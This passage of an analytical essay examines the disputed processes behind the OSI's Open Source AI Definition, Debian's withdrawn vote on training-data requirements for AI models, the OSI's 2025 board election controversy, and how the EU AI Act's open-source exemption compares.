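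If Meta captured the process, it gained very little. Llama 2 failed the test, and OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* reported that the published definition put the OSI in open conflict with Meta. Some companies even complained that the OSI had moved too fast for them to take an official position. Kuhn's explanation fits better than capture. The board had insisted on a definition that existing systems could meet, when very few such systems existed, so whatever the first developers had chosen to release became the standard without anyone having to lobby for it.

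### A list of objections

Johnston's second argument did not depend on the count. In the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum discussion *We heard you*, he quoted Resnick's account of rough consensus at the IETF, argued that the OSI had not resolved the objections about training data, and asked it to delay its release candidate. An OSI representative answered that the process "was not supposed to be democratic" and aimed to represent a wide range of interests. That answers the complaint about votes but not the argument from rough consensus, which isn't democratic either.

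The OSI gave serious reasons for its rule on data, but its report lists the objections to its process "with no added commentary, explanation or judgment". Johnston made his case in a thread that had begun with a request to stop repeating the same points. He said he had been asked to contribute less, and another participant reported losing access to his account after proposing a different rule on data. As with the moderation of Bernstein's posts at the IETF, the people managing the discussion worked for the side the objectors were criticising.

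Karsten Wade, a consultant on open-source communities, wrote in All Things Open's *Consensus and the Open Source AI Definition* that the OSI had to respect rough consensus, and then advised it to release version 1.0 and discuss the objections later. European standards bodies did something similar with their delayed AI drafts, and Wade's approach has the same drawback.

Zacchiroli and Shuji Sado, who had said on the forum that the voting problem raised doubts about the definition's credibility, endorsed version 1.0. Eight of the 13 individual endorsers at the launch had belonged to the working groups. Zacchiroli had explained that he thought the text was potentially good but had the wrong name. The endorsements showed that the signers could live with the definition, but gave little evidence of how many people could not.

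The OSI's older procedure had a safeguard, which was that outsiders wrote the texts. MongoDB wrote its own licence and the OSI only judged it, and the original Open Source Definition came from Debian. The process for the AI definition lacked this safeguard, because the OSI hired the facilitators, controlled the drafting and then judged its own work against a deadline it had set.

### Debian's attempt

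The day after the OSI published its definition, Jonathan Carter called it "incredibly lax" on one of Debian's mailing lists. Debian had an AI policy that the project had never adopted, and in January 2025 a developer pointed out that many people took it for Debian's official position. Mo Zhou, who had been in the OSI's Llama 2 group, decided to put the question to a vote.

Eight developers seconded Zhou's proposal, which opened for discussion on 21 April. It covered models released under a free licence but without the original training data or the training program. According to the text on Debian's page for the resolution, such models would not meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines and could not enter the main archive. Zhou left open whether they could go into "non-free".

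Aigars Mahinovs argued that the weights themselves are the form people prefer to modify, because a company that wants a model for its own field trains a general one further and has no use for the original data. Russ Allbery replied that this was like using a software library without changing it. Programmers rarely want to change the basic C library, he wrote, but Debian still ships its source code because sometimes they do. He also distrusted the argument because it was so convenient. Nobody knew how Debian could handle training data as source code, so everyone had a motive to conclude that it wasn't source code.

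The comparison with a library is not exact, since fine-tuning changes the weights, while calling a library does not change it. But Allbery had a better answer to Mahinovs's other point, that a programmer on a desert island would rather have a bare model than none. He wrote that the same is true of any proprietary program, and Debian keeps those out of its main archive however useful they are.

The proposal was short, and people read it differently. Ian Jackson supported it and took it to mean that both the data and the training software must be in Debian's main archive. An LWN commenter was surprised, because this reading would exclude a model whose data anyone could download but Debian could not lawfully redistribute. Zacchiroli had already asked where Debian would store huge datasets.

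Thorsten Glaser thought the proposal too weak. His *Counter-Proposal* (Glaser, 2025) would have required developers to honour the licence of every work they trained on, and would have barred from the main archive any program written with the help of a non-free model. When Glaser offered the text again in February 2026, a developer answered that it would ban the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter.

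Zhou withdrew Proposal A on 8 May, four days before the normal three-week limit on discussion. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (Zhou, 2025), he wrote that the community was "underprepared to vote" because developers who disagreed with him had had too little time to write rival texts, and a ballot without those texts would be less convincing. He also did not know which packages the rule would remove, and wanted to scan the whole archive for files that might be models. In *Withdrawing my option*, Sam Hartman (2025) dropped a rival text that lacked enough seconds, to prevent an accidental vote.

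### Was it right to wait?

Zhou had good reasons, and one came from Debian's own history. Before the vote, a developer signing as smcv had asked how many packages the resolution would affect and reminded the list that Debian was about to release a new version. He cited the 2004 vote on postponing a change to the Social Contract whose effects few voters had foreseen.

Waiting also caused few problems in the short run. Programs can download a model from the internet when the user needs one, and Zhou's own appendix describes this as common practice. The archive team could keep judging packages one at a time.

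The withdrawal exposed a problem with the procedure, because three weeks is too short to write a careful alternative from scratch. Zhou had warned people well in advance, but most did not start thinking until the three weeks had begun. Branden, replying on Debian's list, compared the project to someone who kicks a can down the road to the coast and then stands over it while a lorry approaches. He warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and thought the OSI had already decided with too little care.

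Zhou expected to need a couple of months. Fifteen months later Debian voted on contributions that developers make with AI tools, but that vote did not settle his question. It was sound to postpone the vote on his question but a mistake not to set a new date. Readers at LWN had suggested the better course of adopting a strict rule for a limited time, perhaps five years, after which it would lapse unless developers voted again. That would have given packagers an answer without making a hasty one permanent.

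### An election that left out the opposition

Kuhn ran for the OSI's board in early 2025 on a joint platform with Richard Fontana, a lawyer and former director. Their main proposal was to repeal the AI definition, according to FOSS Force (2025). They also wanted to change the agreement that every director must sign.

Kuhn (2025) wrote in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that the candidates were asked to sign that agreement within 47 hours, after voting had closed but before anyone outside the OSI knew the result. He and Fontana returned copies with passages struck out. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed after the deadline. The OSI left all three out of the count and announced the new directors from the remaining votes, with 47 valid ballots from affiliated organisations for two seats and 148 from individual supporters for one.

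Hinds defended the decision in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, saying that the agreement had existed for five years and that the candidates had made themselves ineligible. An organisation can reasonably refuse directors who rewrite its terms, but it should check eligibility before people vote, as the OSI has since promised to do. The OSI also had no need to hide the votes, because the polls only advise the board, which appoints directors. It could have published the full count and still declined to seat anyone who had not signed the agreement. An affiliate's representative asked for those figures on the OSI's forum. Without them, nobody can tell how many of the OSI's supporters wanted to repeal the definition.

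In January 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) board cancelled that year's election, with one director opposed. Its *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) called the polls "performatively democratic while being gameable" and representative of only a small group. A working group was to recommend by September a new way of choosing directors. Stefano Maffulli, who led the OSI while the definition was drafted, had left in October 2025. When Duane O'Brien took over in April 2026, FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) reported that the community was still concerned about both the definition and the election.

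The OSI may well be right that a poll with 148 voters cannot represent open source, but about three times as many people voted in it as took part in co-design. Supporters who dislike the definition now have neither a vote nor a procedure for reopening the text. The OSI had planned for a committee to suggest changes every quarter, but version 1.0 is still the text on its site.

### The European Union's own test

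European law described open-source models before the OSI finished its definition. The AI Act, which became law in the summer of 2024, exempts the developers of some general-purpose models from two duties to write technical documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to release the training code or data, but they must still publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

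In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what it would accept as an open licence. A licence does not qualify if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or if it excludes companies with more than a set number of users. The developer may not charge for the model. The Commission does allow narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, which conflicts with the OSI's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose. In the table, "Debian" means Zhou's withdrawn proposal.

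| | OSI, version 1.0 | Debian, 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open terms | Free licence | Free and open-source licence |
| Training code | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not needed |
| Training data | Detailed information | Compulsory | Public summary |
| Who would apply the rule | Nobody for individual systems | The archive team | The AI Office |

The legislators had already written a looser test into the Act than the OSI's. One forum participant had feared that a lax OSI definition would open a loophole in the Act, but a definition that required the data would not have closed it. The OSI also had less reason than it thought to hurry for fear that European regulators would act without the community, since the main decision was already several months old by October 2024.

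The definition can still be useful in politics. Minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2025) record a letter in which members of the European Parliament criticised companies that call their AI open source while restricting its use. The definition's endorsers include the Mozilla Foundation, the Linux company SUSE and a digital agency of the French government. But endorsing it commits an organisation to very little, and it has no gatekeeper like Debian's archive team.

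### Co-design and open review

Co-design reached people who would probably never have joined a mailing list. Rahmat Akintola, who runs a programme for women in machine learning in Accra, joined the OpenCV group after the organisers went looking for participants like her, and later presented the draft at a conference in Dakar. A few meetings are also easier to fit around a job than months of email. However, the OSI's staff picked the systems, the list of components and the arithmetic. Members could answer the staff's questions but had little chance to change them.

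The open forum attracted a narrower group, some of whom posted a great deal. One of them found the negative votes about six months after the groups had cast them, which was possible only because the OSI had published the ballots. The chairs of the IETF's TLS group weighed the replies on ML-KEM but released no analysis, so their critics had nothing comparable to check. The OSI deserves credit for publishing the ballots, even though doing so hurt it.

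Each method would have been more useful at a different stage. Workshops are a good way to find out what a doctor in Ghana or a small laboratory needs from a model, and to produce two or three drafts that reflect those needs. Reviewers could then look for faults in the drafts through an open review, and an independent panel could judge whether the organisers had answered the objections.

That would have taken longer than the deadline allowed, but in October 2024 the OSI could have published the same text as a provisional recommendation, as Kuhn suggested, instead of a final definition, and set a date for reviewing the clause on data. Regulators and companies would have had something to cite, and a developer who kept its data private would have known that it might later lose the label.
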